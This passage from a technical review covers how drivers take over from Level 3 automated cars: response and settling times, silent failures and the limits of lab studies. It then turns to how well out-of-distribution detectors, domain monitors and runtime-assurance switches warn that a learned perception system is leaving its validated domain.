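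The buffer also has to be added to the right prediction. Adding six seconds to the readers' mean of 3.61 seconds gives a budget of 9.6 seconds, by which time 99% of them have responded. One reader in a hundred would have no time left after taking over. In a separate experiment with buffers of three to six seconds, Li and colleagues (2021) found that drivers needed at least four seconds after taking over to keep collisions below a preset rate. Giving 99% of the readers those four seconds would require a budget of about 13.6 seconds.

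Liang and colleagues think that takeover outcomes follow an inverted U as the time budget grows. With very little time, drivers overreact or crash. With more time, they respond more calmly and understand the situation better. Beyond some point, extra seconds add almost no safety and make the handover tedious, so the overall outcome slowly declines.

They based the proposed curve on a qualitative reading of the literature and set out experiments that could measure it. Its "outcome" combines safety with comfort, and most of the decline comes from comfort and efficiency. Few existing experiments could have detected a decline. Of the 11 time-budget studies that Liang and colleagues list, eight recommended a budget at least as long as the longest they had tried. Wan and Wu (2018) tested the widest range, from 3 to 60 seconds, and considered 10 seconds acceptable. Yin and Pan (2020) asked older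 drivers about their experience and found that the drivers preferred 45 seconds to 15.

One safety argument against asking very early is that the driver may not believe the request. A driver alerted to fog two minutes ahead looks up from a book and sees a clear road and a car that is driving well. Liang and colleagues take this concern from Huang and Pitts (2022), who warned that drivers may treat an early request as a false alarm and ignore it. But Huang and Pitts compared time budgets of four and seven seconds and recommended seven, so their experiment can't show when a request becomes too early to be credible.

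The calculation of when a detector is worthwhile assumed that false alarms don't slow the response to real ones, which these driver experiments hardly test. Every request in Eriksson and Stanton's simulator came without a visible reason and the drivers kept complying, but they had been told to, and each drive lasted only about 15 minutes. A commuter who has had ten needless requests in a month might well respond more slowly.

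Telling the driver the reason for a takeover request and the time remaining would probably help. In Zhang and colleagues' data, drivers respond about half a second sooner when they can anticipate a request. Some researchers recommend issuing requests in stages, such as an early notice of fog ahead well before the demand to take the wheel. The early notice can rest on weaker evidence, since a false one makes the driver glance up but doesn't interrupt them.

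### Touching the wheel and regaining control

A driver who responds quickly may still respond badly. The *Literature Review of Handover Issues* from Venturer, a British driverless-car project, describes an experiment by Merat and Jamson (2009) in which drivers responded to the handover signal immediately but then braked less effectively than people who had been driving manually.

*Transition to manual* (Merat, Jamson and colleagues, 2014) tracked drivers for a minute after the automation switched off. The 37 people analysed all had more than ten years' driving experience and drove in a moving simulator at 70 mph. In one drive, the automation switched off every six minutes. In another, it switched off whenever the driver had looked away from the centre of the road for ten seconds. Each time, the driver had to steer and control the speed until the automation came back on a minute later.

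For about ten seconds after the switch-off, drivers made few steering corrections. Then the corrections rose sharply and the car began to wander in its lane. Steering took 35 to 40 seconds to settle, by which time the car had travelled more than a kilometre. Drivers' gaze stayed fairly steadily on the road after a scheduled switch-off, but remained erratic for up to 40 seconds after a switch-off for inattention.

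Merat and colleagues think drivers did better in the scheduled drive because the switch-off was predictable. They may be right, but the comparison can't show this, because in the other drive every driver was looking away when the automation switched off. As Eriksson notes, the automation also gave no advance request to take over, which probably lengthened the delay.

Gruden, Tomažič and Jakus (2024), in *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving*, found much shorter times. They combined two simulator experiments, with 30 and 28 drivers and 704 takeovers. The drivers played a puzzle game on a phone while the car drove through a town. Five seconds before the automation became unavailable, a tone with a countdown signaled them to take over. Gruden and colleagues counted a measurement as stable once it no longer differed significantly from any later one.

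| Measurement | Time after takeover until stable |
|---|---|
| Share of time looking away from the road | 2 s |
| Pupil size, a sign of mental load | 6 s |
| Steering | 8 s |
| Speed | 8 to 10 s |
| Skin conductance, a sign of arousal | not stable when measurement ended |

Their last measurement window began 12 seconds after the takeover, so they could not have detected a settling time of 35 seconds. Their drivers also had a warning and were driving more slowly than Merat's. In other experiments that Gruden and colleagues cite, drivers took longer. Kim and colleagues asked drivers to say "stable" once they felt fully in control, which took an average of 11.5, 22.7 and 28.7 seconds in three experiments. In another study, five minutes after taking over, about a quarter of drivers still spent more than ten seconds of each minute outside their lane.

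Gruden and colleagues suggest that a time budget should cover both the response and the settling time. An average takeover time of 2.72 seconds plus eight seconds for steering to settle makes almost 11 seconds. With Merat's figures, the total is around 40 seconds. Whether a driver needs all of this time depends on the hazard. Braking for a stationary queue on a straight road doesn't require steady steering first, but in fog on a bend the driver has to judge the speed and hold the lane from the beginning. If the car then switches off all assistance at the first touch of the wheel, the driver loses help when it is most needed. It would be safer for the car to slow down and keep helping with the steering for a while.

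### Sleepy drivers and long drives

A takeover might fail altogether if the driver is asleep. Liang and colleagues distinguish drowsiness, a strong inclination to sleep, from fatigue, which can come from boredom as well as effort. A driver can be fatigued without being drowsy, but either condition leaves fewer mental resources for working out what is happening.

The experiments give little idea of how slow a sleeping driver would be. In the few comparisons that Zhang and colleagues found, drivers with their eyes closed took 1.19 seconds longer to take over than alert drivers with no task. But closing one's eyes in a laboratory isn't the same as being asleep, and someone who has just woken up may be confused as well as slow. Zhang and colleagues mention a driver asleep at the wheel as an example of the extreme cases that cause accidents and that average times don't capture.

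Results are mixed on whether longer periods of automated driving worsen takeover performance. According to Gruden and colleagues, Feldhütter and colleagues found no difference in performance between drivers who took over after 5 minutes and those who took over after 20, although the 20-minute group took longer to look back at the road. Bourrelly and colleagues found that longer periods made performance worse. Even 20 minutes is short compared with the motorway journeys on which people would most like to stop driving.

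### When no request comes

In a silent failure, the driver receives no request to take over and has to notice the problem unaided. Eriksson describes a 1997 experiment by Stanton and colleagues in which adaptive cruise control, a system that keeps a set distance from the car in front, was made to fail without warning. More than a third of the drivers did not regain control of the car.

Even drivers who do respond are late. In a later experiment by Young and Stanton (2007), the automation failed just as the car in front braked. Drivers took 2.1 seconds to brake if they had been using adaptive cruise control and 2.5 seconds if the car had also been steering, compared with about one second for manual driving in other studies. The simulator study *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* also found that drivers began to respond to hazards later, and came closer to a collision,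 when supervising the automation than when driving manually. When driving manually, most of them had acted before the hazard fully developed.

*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) tested whether inattention alone explains these drivers' behaviour, with 106 drivers in real cars on a track. The automation was highly reliable but needed supervision, and the researchers explained its limits to the drivers. Reminders kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. After 30 minutes, the car in front moved out of the lane to reveal a stationary car or a garbage bag, and the automation did not respond.

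Of 76 drivers, 21 (28%) crashed into the object while looking at it. With a sample of this size, the true rate could plausibly be from 19% to 39%. Victor and colleagues conclude that these drivers saw the object but did not understand that they had to act, because half an hour of good driving by the car had led them to expect it to deal with the object.

A takeover request attracts the driver's attention and also tells the driver that the car will not handle the situation. The drivers on the test track were already looking at the object and lacked only that information. Zhang and colleagues' estimate of a request's benefit, 0.58 seconds, therefore understates its value, because it compares the average times of drivers who responded and leaves out any who never did.

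### Bainbridge's argument

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why this kind of failure is hard to avoid. Designers automate a process because they consider people unreliable, but they leave people the tasks they don't know how to automate. Those tasks are watching the automation, which people do badly when almost nothing happens, and taking over when it fails.

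Operators who rarely control a process by hand gradually lose the skill they need to take over. Automation tends to fail in unusual conditions, so the operator is out of practice when the task is hardest. More reliable automation makes this worse because it gives the operator even less practice. Bainbridge's examples were industrial plants, but the driver in the fog has the same problem. After a year of letting the car handle the motorway, the driver first has to take over when visibility is worst.

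The driver experiments support the part of this argument about attention. People supervising automation respond later than people driving manually, and in Victor and colleagues' test-track experiment, reliable automation left many drivers unprepared to intervene. Level 3 relieves drivers of the impossible task of monitoring the automation, but they then know even less about the situation when asked to take over.

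The experiments don't test Bainbridge's claim that skill erodes. Merat's participants had driven for at least ten years and spent a few hours at most with the automation, so their unsteady steering can't be due to lost skill. It must come from something that acts faster, such as not knowing the car's position and speed or not having the feel of the wheel. To test the claim, researchers would have to compare drivers before and after months of using automation.

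Drivers respond a full second faster on their second takeover, which suggests that a single rehearsal teaches them the procedure. Zhang and colleagues recommend training drivers rather than inventing new warning signals. But controlling a sliding car is a different skill from knowing which button to press, and none of these experiments shows that one rehearsal preserves that skill, or how long the benefit of the rehearsal lasts.

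### Estimating whether the driver is ready

If drivers differ so much, the car could try to estimate how ready its driver is and request a takeover earlier when readiness is low. Cameras can follow the head and eyes, sensors can detect hands on the wheel and feet near the pedals, and wearable devices can measure heart rate. A model then predicts the takeover time from these signals and the traffic situation.

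A common measure of attention is how much of the time the driver looks near the centre of the road. Merat and colleagues measured this as the share of fixations inside a circle six degrees across, centred on the point where the driver looked most often. Over the first minute of manual driving, the share averaged 73% after a scheduled switch-off and 72% after a switch-off for inattention. A difference between the two appeared only when they divided the minute into five-second intervals. A monitor that averages over too long a period can therefore miss a driver whose attention is still unstable.

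Liang and colleagues compare the possible signals by how consistently studies have confirmed them. Their table lists sensors for the hands and feet as widely validated, and eye cameras and physiological devices as still "emerging". Their text, however, calls gaze a consistently validated signal that is ready for use. Both the table and the text describe physiological signals as fragile. Gruden and colleagues, for example, lost many heart-rate readings from their wristbands because drivers moved their arms during the takeover, when the data would be needed.

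A signal can be related to takeover time and still be poor at identifying the drivers who will take over badly. Testing that ability requires measuring how many bad takeovers a monitor predicts and how many drivers it wrongly flags. Liang and colleagues call for such comparisons, including tests in situations the model was not developed for.

Monitors probably predict the speed of a takeover better than its quality. In Gruden and colleagues' experiments, drivers looked back at the road within two seconds, but their steering took eight seconds to settle. For about six seconds, a camera-based monitor would have classified them as attentive although they were not yet in full control. The 21 drivers who crashed in Victor and colleagues' track experiments had their eyes on the object, and the reminders had kept their hands on the wheel, so a monitor that tracked eyes and hands would have classified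 them as ready.

The rule for when a takeover request is worth making uses q, the chance that the driver responds in time, and pₒ, the chance of harm once the driver has taken over. Gaze and hand position help estimate q, but they are much less useful for estimating pₒ, which depends on whether the driver understands the situation.

Drivers also adapt to what the car measures. In the drive where Merat and colleagues' system switched off for inattention, about half the drivers had learned by the third switch-off to keep it running by facing the road. This achieved what the designers wanted only if the drivers were also thinking about the road.

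### Whether the results hold outside the laboratory

Participants in these experiments know that some event is coming, and often they have already been through one. In 92 of the 129 studies that Zhang and colleagues pooled, the same people drove under several conditions. Since a second takeover is about a second faster than a first, the average of 2.72 seconds is too low for someone who hasn't had a request for months. Victor and colleagues partly avoided this problem by giving their drivers half an hour of uneventful driving before the conflict, but they could not reproduce the effect of a year of it.

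A simulator can bias the results the other way, because drivers who are in no physical danger may take their time. Eriksson repeated the self-paced experiment on English motorways with 12 drivers, who each drove a Tesla with a safety driver beside them. The median takeover time was 3.1 seconds, compared with 4.6 seconds for the drivers who had watched the road in the simulator. The slowest response on the motorway took 15.4 seconds.

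Eriksson cites a correlation of 0.97 between the road and simulator times as support for using simulators. But Eriksson sorted both sets of times from shortest to longest before comparing them, and two sorted lists of reaction times will nearly always correlate strongly. The comparison does show that the two distributions have a similar shape, with most responses close together and a long tail of slow ones. The difference in the medians may also have causes other than danger, since the Tesla drivers used a lever beside the steering wheel instead of the simulator's touchscreen and had taken extra driver training. Liang and colleagues calculate that takeovers recorded by car makers on public roads are faster still, averaging 1.14 seconds.

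Simulators seem to be good enough for ranking conditions by takeover time. If holding a phone delays drivers in a simulator, it very probably delays them on the road. In Zhang and colleagues' statistical model, the simulator's realism made no significant difference to takeover time. The exact times in seconds are less reliable, and Zhang and colleagues warn against using their averages to decide how large a time budget is safe.

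The hardest problem is sample size. Many studies had about 20 participants, which is enough to estimate an average. Pooling the averages of 129 studies makes the estimate more precise but adds no information about the slowest drivers, who matter most for safety. Gruden and colleagues recorded 704 takeovers. If a study of that size had no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.4%, or one in 235. To show with the same confidence that fewer than one takeover in 10,000 fails, researchers would need about 30,000 in a row without a failure, under the conditions in which people will use the system. Zhang and colleagues ask researchers to publish the time of every individual takeover, so that others can at least pool the slow ones.

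## How well detectors in learned systems perform in tests

The time needed to detect an exit depends on how clearly each reading separates the inside of the domain from the outside. Tests of real detectors give some idea of how clear that separation is. Detectors fall into three main families: rules about declared conditions, scores computed from the model itself, and monitors trained to predict an exit or a failure. Most published tests use single images, so they measure how often a detector is right but not how soon it detects an exit.

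### Rules about declared conditions

The simplest detector is a rule that checks position, speed or visibility against declared limits, as in Shakeri's specification. Engineers can read and verify such rules. If a quantity changes steadily, a rule can also estimate the time left:

time to exit ≈ (current value − limit) / rate of decrease

If visibility is 400 metres and falling by 5 metres a second, and the limit is 200 metres, the car has about 40 seconds before visibility reaches the limit. The estimate fails if the car drives into a dense fog bank, where visibility can drop almost at once.

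Limits on single quantities cannot describe how several vehicles interact. Saxena, Grundt and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Runtime Detection of Novel Traffic Situations*, therefore write each known traffic situation as a logical formula S and collect the formulas in a catalogue. The monitor treats the current situation σ as known if it satisfies at least one of them:

known(σ) ⇔ σ satisfies some S in the catalogue

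They tried a catalogue of three formulas in a driving simulator. They wanted test vehicles to record only new situations, because a car's sensors can produce about 5 gigabytes of data per second. If used to detect exits from the validated domain, the catalogue would have the same weakness as Shakeri's specification. One formula requires only that the car be in its lane with no other car in range, so it would still be satisfied in fog or with a fallen load on the road.

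### Scores from the model itself

A rule can only check conditions that somebody thought to list. The second family of detectors uses the model's own calculations to detect unfamiliar inputs. An image classifier computes a raw score z, called a logit, for each of its classes and converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one.

The oldest method takes the highest of these probabilities, the maximum softmax probability, and raises an alarm if it is low:

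p = max over classes c of exp(z_c) / Σ exp(z_k)

This number depends only on the differences between logits. With two classes, logits of 12 and 8 give a probability of 98.2%, and so do logits of 4 and 0, although the second input matched neither class strongly. The energy score keeps the overall level:

energy score = ln Σ exp(z_k)

It is 12.02 for the first input and 4.02 for the second, so a threshold of 8 would flag only the second.

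Distance methods look at an earlier stage of the model, where it represents the image as a long list of numbers called features. Engineers compute the average features μ_c of each class in the training data and their covariance Σ, which describes how the features vary together. The Mahalanobis distance of a new input with features e is

d² = min over classes c of (e − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e − μ_c)

A difference counts for more in a direction where the training data vary little. A related method measures the distance to the nearest training examples instead of to the class averages.

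An ensemble consists of several models trained separately for the same task. Suppose two models both give a 50% chance that an object is a pedestrian. Their average is 50%, but it would also be 50% if one model were certain that it was a pedestrian and the other were certain that it was not. To tell these cases apart, the detector subtracts the average uncertainty of the individual models from the uncertainty of their combined prediction:

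disagreement = H(average prediction) − average of H(each prediction)

H is entropy, which measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. The disagreement is zero in the first case and at its maximum in the second.

### Results on unfamiliar images

The usual test uses a classifier trained on ImageNet-1k, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Researchers set the detector's threshold so that it wrongly flags 5% of ImageNet-1k images, then measure how many images from outside the 1,000 classes it misses. A detector that flagged images at random at the same rate would miss 95% of them.

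*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 detectors on 15 sets of unfamiliar images. For some of these sets, the table gives the lowest miss rate that any detector achieved with the classifier EVA02-L.

| Unfamiliar images | Missed at a 5% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|
| iNaturalist plants | 1.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 5.8% |
| NINCO | 16.9% |
| Textures | 21.2% |
| SSB-hard | 33.1% |
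| IN1k-OOD | 48.2% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 65.0% |

The last set, their own, consists of 655 photographs that ImageNet's creators had put in one of its 1,000 classes but that belong in none of them. One shows a Denison barb, a freshwater fish, labelled as an electric ray. People had once accepted these labels, so the images closely resemble the training data.

Even these figures are too favorable to the detectors, because Rozumnyi and colleagues picked the best one for each set after seeing the results. Three different methods did best on the plants, NINCO and IN1k-OOD. An engineer who doesn't know what the system will encounter has to choose one in advance. On the other hand, some of the older sets contain images that do belong to ImageNet classes, which makes the miss rates on those sets look too high.

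A single method can do far worse. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) and *Don't Replace, Complement* (2026) report results for ImageNet classifiers. The "near" results are averages over SSB-hard and NINCO, and the "far" results are averages over plants, textures and OpenImage-O.

| Score | Missed, near (*Bounding Box*) | Missed, near (*Don't Replace*) | Missed, far (*Don't Replace*) |
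|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 82% | 74% | 72% |
| Energy | 93% | 91% | 96% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 66% | not listed | not listed |
| Nearest neighbours | 70% | not listed | not listed |

In the last column, the energy score does no better than random alarms, even on images that differ greatly from the training data. *Don't Replace, Complement* proposes adding a second signal from the model's features. This lowers the miss rate on near images from 91% to 80% for the energy score and from 74% to 60% for the softmax probability, but both still miss most of these images.

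Some detectors seem to do much better because engineers tuned them on examples of unfamiliar images. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, tested whether the improvement carries over to unfamiliar images from another source. They measured performance with AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a random unfamiliar image a more alarming score than a random familiar one. Guessing gives 50%.

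As a baseline they used a formula with nothing to tune:

S = log(smallest distance to a class) − log(variance of the distances to all classes)

The formula gives a high score to an image that is about equally far from every class. On ImageNet it reached 89.1%. A simple linear detector fitted to the model's features reached 98.9% on test images from the same source as its fitting examples, but only 91.7% on images from a new source. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, the fitted detector fell from 94.5% to 74.7% when the source changed, below the formula's 80.8%. It had mostly learned to recognise one particular collection of images. Tuning a single constant on a separate validation set did not cause such a drop.

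A detector trained on recordings of fog may detect fog very well but be worse than an untuned detector at spotting smoke or a dirty lens. Engineers can find this out only by testing it on a kind of domain exit that they left out of the training data entirely.

Mistakes in building a test can also make a detector look worse than it is. In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) got an AUROC of 32.6% on scanned documents, well below chance. Memos, the supposedly unfamiliar class, were in the training data, so the detector correctly treated them as familiar. After Balachandran removed them and retrained the model, the AUROC rose to 91.1%. A check of 24 standard pairs of image sets found no sign that this mistake is common in them.

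### The criticism that detectors answer the wrong question

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that better scores will not solve the problem. A detector should establish whether an input comes from a different source than the training data. Softmax and energy scores instead measure whether the model is unsure which class to choose, and distance methods measure whether the features are unusual. An unfamiliar input can still be classified confidently or have ordinary features.

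A classifier trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks was tested on pictures of dogs. Its training had not required it to learn the features that distinguish dogs from cats, so it represented the two almost identically. The Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from the familiar images with an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing. Detectors that rely on the model's uncertainty can also make the opposite error and flag familiar images as unfamiliar. For example, many ordinary ImageNet photographs show several objects, which makes the model's label uncertain even though the images are familiar.

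Li and colleagues also examined the usual remedies:

- Larger models learn more features, but even the largest one they tested lacked some of those needed to separate the hardest unfamiliar images.
- Ensembles and similar methods measure uncertainty about which model is right. This uncertainty shrinks as the training data grow, even though unfamiliar inputs still exist.
- Training the model to be unsure about a collection of outliers helped it to detect many new classes, but lowered its accuracy by more than ten percentage points on familiar objects in altered images.
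- An extra "none of these" class worked only for things that resembled the examples in it.

Guérin and colleagues had already criticized the goal of detecting unfamiliar inputs, arguing that monitors should detect errors directly instead. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) follows this view and counts a monitor as good if it rejects wrong predictions and accepts correct ones, wherever the inputs come from.

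The two criticisms partly conflict. If the aim is to catch errors, the model's uncertainty about the label is not obviously the wrong thing to measure, because the model may well mislabel an ambiguous image. But the dog example remains a problem under either view. A classifier whose only labels are aeroplane, cat and truck will always mislabel a dog, and if it does so confidently, neither kind of monitor will detect the error.

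Replies to Li and colleagues have mostly narrowed their criticism rather than rejected it. Balachandran calls the document study complementary to theirs, because its fault lay in one test and was easy to remove. After that correction, a simple classifier given labelled examples of familiar and unfamiliar inputs could separate the two almost perfectly in most settings, but detectors without such examples still could not.

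Rozumnyi and colleagues found the same gap in models that compare images with written labels. When they gave these models a list of plausible wrong answers generated by a language model, the lowest miss rate on their hard images was about 51%. When they supplied the correct names of the unfamiliar objects, it fell to 6%. The models' features contained the necessary information, so Li and colleagues' objection that the features are missing does not apply to most of these images. But the detector needed the names of the unfamiliar objects, which nobody can supply in operation.

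Dario and colleagues combined monitors with different purposes in their runway experiment. The first checked whether the aircraft was inside the approach cone. The second measured four properties of each image (brightness, saturation, entropy and the amount of edges) and rejected the image if any of them was extreme compared with the training images. The third checked for signs of error inside the model. It recorded the model's final-layer values during correct detections, sorted them into groups and drew a box around each group. If a new image's values fell outside every box, the monitor rejected the result.

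The reported results are shares of all images. Recalculating them as separate shares of the images the system got wrong and the images it got right shows how well each monitor tells the two groups apart.

| Monitor | Wrong results rejected | Correct results rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Approach cone | 23% | 20% |
| Image properties | 20% | 19% |
| Model's internal values | 20% | 8% |
| All three | 48% | 39% |

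The first two hardly did better than rejecting images at random. The third was clearly better but still missed four errors in five. The three combined caught about half the errors but also rejected nearly two in five correct results, which Dario and colleagues consider too many for a safety-critical system.

The tests on simulated fog are closer to the problem of giving an early warning. In the heaviest fog, the image-property monitor rejected 96% of the wrong results, but also 94% of the correct ones. In the lightest fog, it rejected 37% of the wrong results and 41% of the correct ones. The monitor detected that thick fog was unusual, but in light fog, when a driver would most need the warning, its rejections gave no useful indication of whether the model was failing.

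### Monitors that predict an exit

The third family of detectors uses a sequence of observations instead of a single image. A slight loss of contrast is weak evidence that the car is leaving its validated domain, but ten seconds of falling contrast while other cars' fog lights come on is stronger evidence. Engineers label each moment in a recording by whether the system left its domain or failed within a set period, such as the next ten seconds, and train a model to predict the label.

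The recordings can come from test drives on which a safety driver took over. They show real traffic, but the labels record the driver's decisions. A cautious driver takes over when the car would have coped, and the monitor learns to predict that caution. In a simulator, engineers can let the car continue and see whether it fails.

Torfah, Seshia and their co-workers developed a method of this kind, which *Runtime Monitors for Operational Design Domains of Black-Box ML-Models* describes. It treats the learned system as a black box and needs no access to its features or logits. Their definition of an ODD also differs from the maker's declaration. They mean the conditions in which using the learned component doesn't endanger the whole system, so the boundary has to be found by experiment. In outline, the method works like this:

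1. Run the system in many situations. Record the quantities that a monitor could observe in operation, and whether the system stayed safe.
2. Train a monitor to predict from a sequence of these observations whether the system is about to leave its ODD.
3. Run further tests and look for cases where the monitor's prediction was wrong.
4. Add these counterexamples to the training data, train again, and repeat until the tests find too few errors to matter.

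The third step uses simulation efficiently because counterexamples show where the monitor's boundary is wrong, whereas most random drives are easy for the monitor and do not improve it. In the fog example, the method might show that the car can handle 150 metres of visibility at 50 km/h but not at 100 km/h. Separate limits on visibility and speed cannot express this.

A monitor's final test must use fresh random simulator runs, because a search for counterexamples deliberately picks unusual ones. If 300 such random runs produce no wrong prediction, the true error rate is below 1% with 95% confidence. But this holds only for the mix of situations in the simulator. For example, if the simulator doesn't include low sun reflecting off wet asphalt, more runs won't reveal any errors it causes.

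The monitor also has to cope with sensors that give an incomplete picture. Torfah (2025), in *Runtime Monitoring under Uncertainty in Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems*, gives a general condition for an alarm. Let o be the sequence of observations and ω a possible history of what really happened. The monitor should raise an alarm exactly when

Σ over ω of d(ω) × μ(o | ω) × r(ω) > λ

where d(ω) is how likely the history is in general, μ(o | ω) is the chance that it would produce these observations, r(ω) is its risk, and λ is the threshold. Torfah's example is an aircraft coming in to land while an imperfect vision system looks for vehicles on the ground.

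In the case of the fog, suppose that the car is in clear air 98% of the time and entering fog 2% of the time. A certain run of low-contrast images appears in 5% of clear stretches and 80% of foggy ones. The risk of harm is 1% in clear air and 50% in the fog. The sum is

0.98 × 0.05 × 0.01 + 0.02 × 0.80 × 0.50 ≈ 0.0085

The observations have a probability of 0.065, and dividing by this gives an expected risk of 13%. The car is still more likely to be in clear air than in fog, but 13% could well be enough for a warning. The calculation needs a realistic model of how often each history occurs and what the sensors would report, and errors in that model directly affect the estimated risk.

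### From accuracy to warning time

The image benchmarks do not show events in sequence, so they cannot be used to measure how much warning a detector gives. Their false-alarm rate is also too high for a car to alert the driver on the basis of single images. At ten images a second, a rate of 5% means a false alarm every two seconds on average, so the car would have to combine results from many images first.

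CUSUM gives a rough estimate of how long that might take. Suppose the detector flags 5% of familiar images, flags unfamiliar ones at the rates Rozumnyi and colleagues measured, and tells CUSUM only whether each image was flagged. If CUSUM is set to allow one false takeover request per 10 hours, the estimated delays are as follows.

| Unfamiliar images | Flagged per image | Average delay | Distance at 100 km/h |
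|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist plants | 98.8% | 0.4 s | 12 m |
| NINCO | 83.1% | 0.6 s | 17 m |
| IN1k-OOD | 51.8% | 1.4 s | 40 m |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 35.0% | 2.9 s | 82 m |

These encouraging delays hold only if each image gives the detector an independent chance to notice the problem. If the detector misses an object because the model's features for it look familiar, it will probably miss the same object in the next few images too. In the worst case, it would detect 35% of the hard objects immediately and never detect the other 65%. Real performance must lie between these extremes, and measuring it requires tests on continuous recordings.

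To measure warning time properly, a test has to record when the alarm went off, when the system left its domain or failed, and how often the detector raised alarms on drives where neither happened. Without this false alarm rate, a lead time is meaningless, because even random alarms will precede some failures. A device that raised alarms at random, once a minute on average, would sound in the ten seconds before 15% of failures. If it raised one every ten seconds on average, it would do so before 63% of them.

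The average lead time can mislead too. If a monitor gives 20 seconds' warning of half the failures and none of the rest, its average is 10 seconds, but half the drivers get no warning. A more useful measure is the percentage of all failures, detected or missed, for which the driver gets a warning early enough to respond and act. An estimated 99% of drivers who were reading would respond within 9.6 seconds, not counting the time they would then need to act.

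Even continuous recordings can't show what would have happened if the car or driver had responded to the alarm. If the car had slowed down at the first sign of fog, the recorded failure might never have occurred, or another car might have hit it from behind. Recordings also can't show whether drivers would still respond after a month of false alarms. And a test set in which half the drives end in failure is a poor guide to what share of alarms will be genuine on real roads, where failures are rare.

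### A flight test over a landing site

Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025), in *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*, tested a monitor on a real aircraft. The task was to check a landing pad for people just before an air taxi lands. A hexacopter stood in for the taxi and mannequins for the people, and the team used a neural network to detect the mannequins in images from a downward-facing camera. The team, from the German Aerospace Center, flew the hexacopter at Cochstedt airport in October 2022.

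Four sub-monitors checked conditions that affect the images:

- height above the ground, from 20 to 50 metres
- speed, up to 10 metres a second
- camera angle, within 10 degrees of vertical
- position, inside a set of virtual fences around the test area

The team based these limits on the available training data and their own judgement. A separate monitor checked the four image properties that Dario and colleagues later used. A switch treated the network's output as trustworthy only if none of the monitors raised a warning. The operator on the ground saw the camera image with the detections and warnings drawn on it.

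The team varied the conditions on twelve flights, often going well beyond the limits. They flew at heights of 10 and 80 metres, at a speed of 15 metres a second, and with the camera tilted by 45 degrees. They then labelled 587 of the 6,993 images by hand.

| | All labelled images | Images inside the limits |
|---|---|---|
| Share of detections that were real (precision) | 74% | 96% |
| Share of mannequins detected (recall) | 51% | 87% |

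Here the declared domain predicted errors far better than in the runway experiment. One likely reason is that the team deliberately tested far outside it. A mannequin seen from 80 metres covers very few pixels, and a tilted camera shows it from an angle that the training data may not contain. The test doesn't show how performance changes just beyond 50 metres, where an early warning would have to distinguish good conditions from bad. Even inside the limits, the network missed 13% of the mannequins, and the domain monitor could not have detected those misses.

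For the last flight, the team put three layers of transparent tape over the lens. The height, speed and camera angle were all within limits, so checks on those could not have caught the fault. Brightness, saturation and entropy hardly changed, but the edge measure stayed at or below 0.01 with the tape, compared with at least 0.1 in the comparison flights. A threshold between these values would have perfectly separated the taped flight from the others, but the team identified the gap after the flight and for only one strong, artificial kind of blur.

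Torens and colleagues did not measure how far in advance the monitor could warn a pilot of an exit, and they had not connected it to the autopilot. They suggest several warning levels inside the limits, so that the pilot has time to react before the aircraft crosses the last one. The margin required is the aircraft's speed towards the limit multiplied by the time the pilot needs. If the aircraft approaches the fence at 10 metres a second and the pilot needs 10 seconds, the warning would have to come 100 metres before the fence. With the same 10 seconds, an aircraft descending at 2 metres a second would need a warning 20 metres above the lower height limit, which is two thirds of the permitted 30-metre band.

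That lower limit also means that the network is outside its declared domain for the last 20 metres of every landing. At 2 metres a second this takes 10 seconds, long enough for somebody to walk onto the pad. It is easy to predict when the system will leave the domain, but it would still need training data from lower heights or another way of watching the pad.

Guidance from the European regulator EASA covers much of this chain. EASA asks applicants to monitor whether inputs stay within the specified limits and distribution, whether outputs stay within performance limits, and whether the system's confidence is high enough. It also asks that users be told about unsafe operating conditions in time to take corrective action. Torens and colleagues discuss selected objectives and do not claim full compliance. They classify their system as support for a human decision because the pilot still looks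 at the image and decides whether to land.

### Switching to a simpler controller

An alarm can warn the pilot, or it can trigger an automatic switch to a simpler controller that engineers have been able to verify. The aviation standard ASTM F3269-21 describes the second arrangement, called runtime assurance. A complex function flies the aircraft, a safety system monitors it, and a switch transfers control to a recovery function if the system detects that a threshold has been crossed.

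The threshold must leave the recovery function enough room to work. For a car approaching an obstacle, the recovery function could be plain braking. If x is the distance to the obstacle, v the speed, b the braking rate and Δ the time between checks, the learned system can stay in control as long as

x > v² / (2b) + v × Δ

At 100 km/h, with braking at 5 m/s² and ten checks a second, the limit is 80 metres. At that distance the monitor applies the brakes while the car can still stop, whatever the learned system does, so it doesn't have to detect unfamiliar inputs or predict errors.

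This guarantee holds only if x is measured correctly and the brakes perform as assumed. On a wet road where the car can brake at only 3 m/s², the limit is 131 metres. If the distance comes from the same camera that the fog has obscured, the monitor fails along with the system it checks. The air-taxi monitor partly avoids this by taking height, speed and position from other sensors.

Torens and colleagues mention two designs for keeping a taxiing aircraft on the centre line. One, by Cofer and colleagues, has a runtime-assurance system that uses position and inertial sensors to check for large deviations. The other, by He, Schumann and colleagues, has a monitor that detects when the network's performance is degrading and switches to another network or to a traditional controller. The standard does not specify where to put the threshold or how to switch. A system that returns to the learned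 controller as soon as conditions look normal may switch back and forth near the boundary, but if it never returns, one false alarm ends the use of the learned function for the rest of the flight.

A related design makes time for a slower and more thorough check. Suppose the check takes τ seconds and the car knows that the next s metres are clear. It can wait for the result safely if it could still stop afterwards:

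v × τ + v² / (2b) ≤ s

With 100 metres of clear road and braking at 5 m/s², the highest safe speed depends on the check as follows.

| Time for the check | Highest speed |
|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 105 km/h |
| 2 s | 83 km/h |
| 5 s | 55 km/h |

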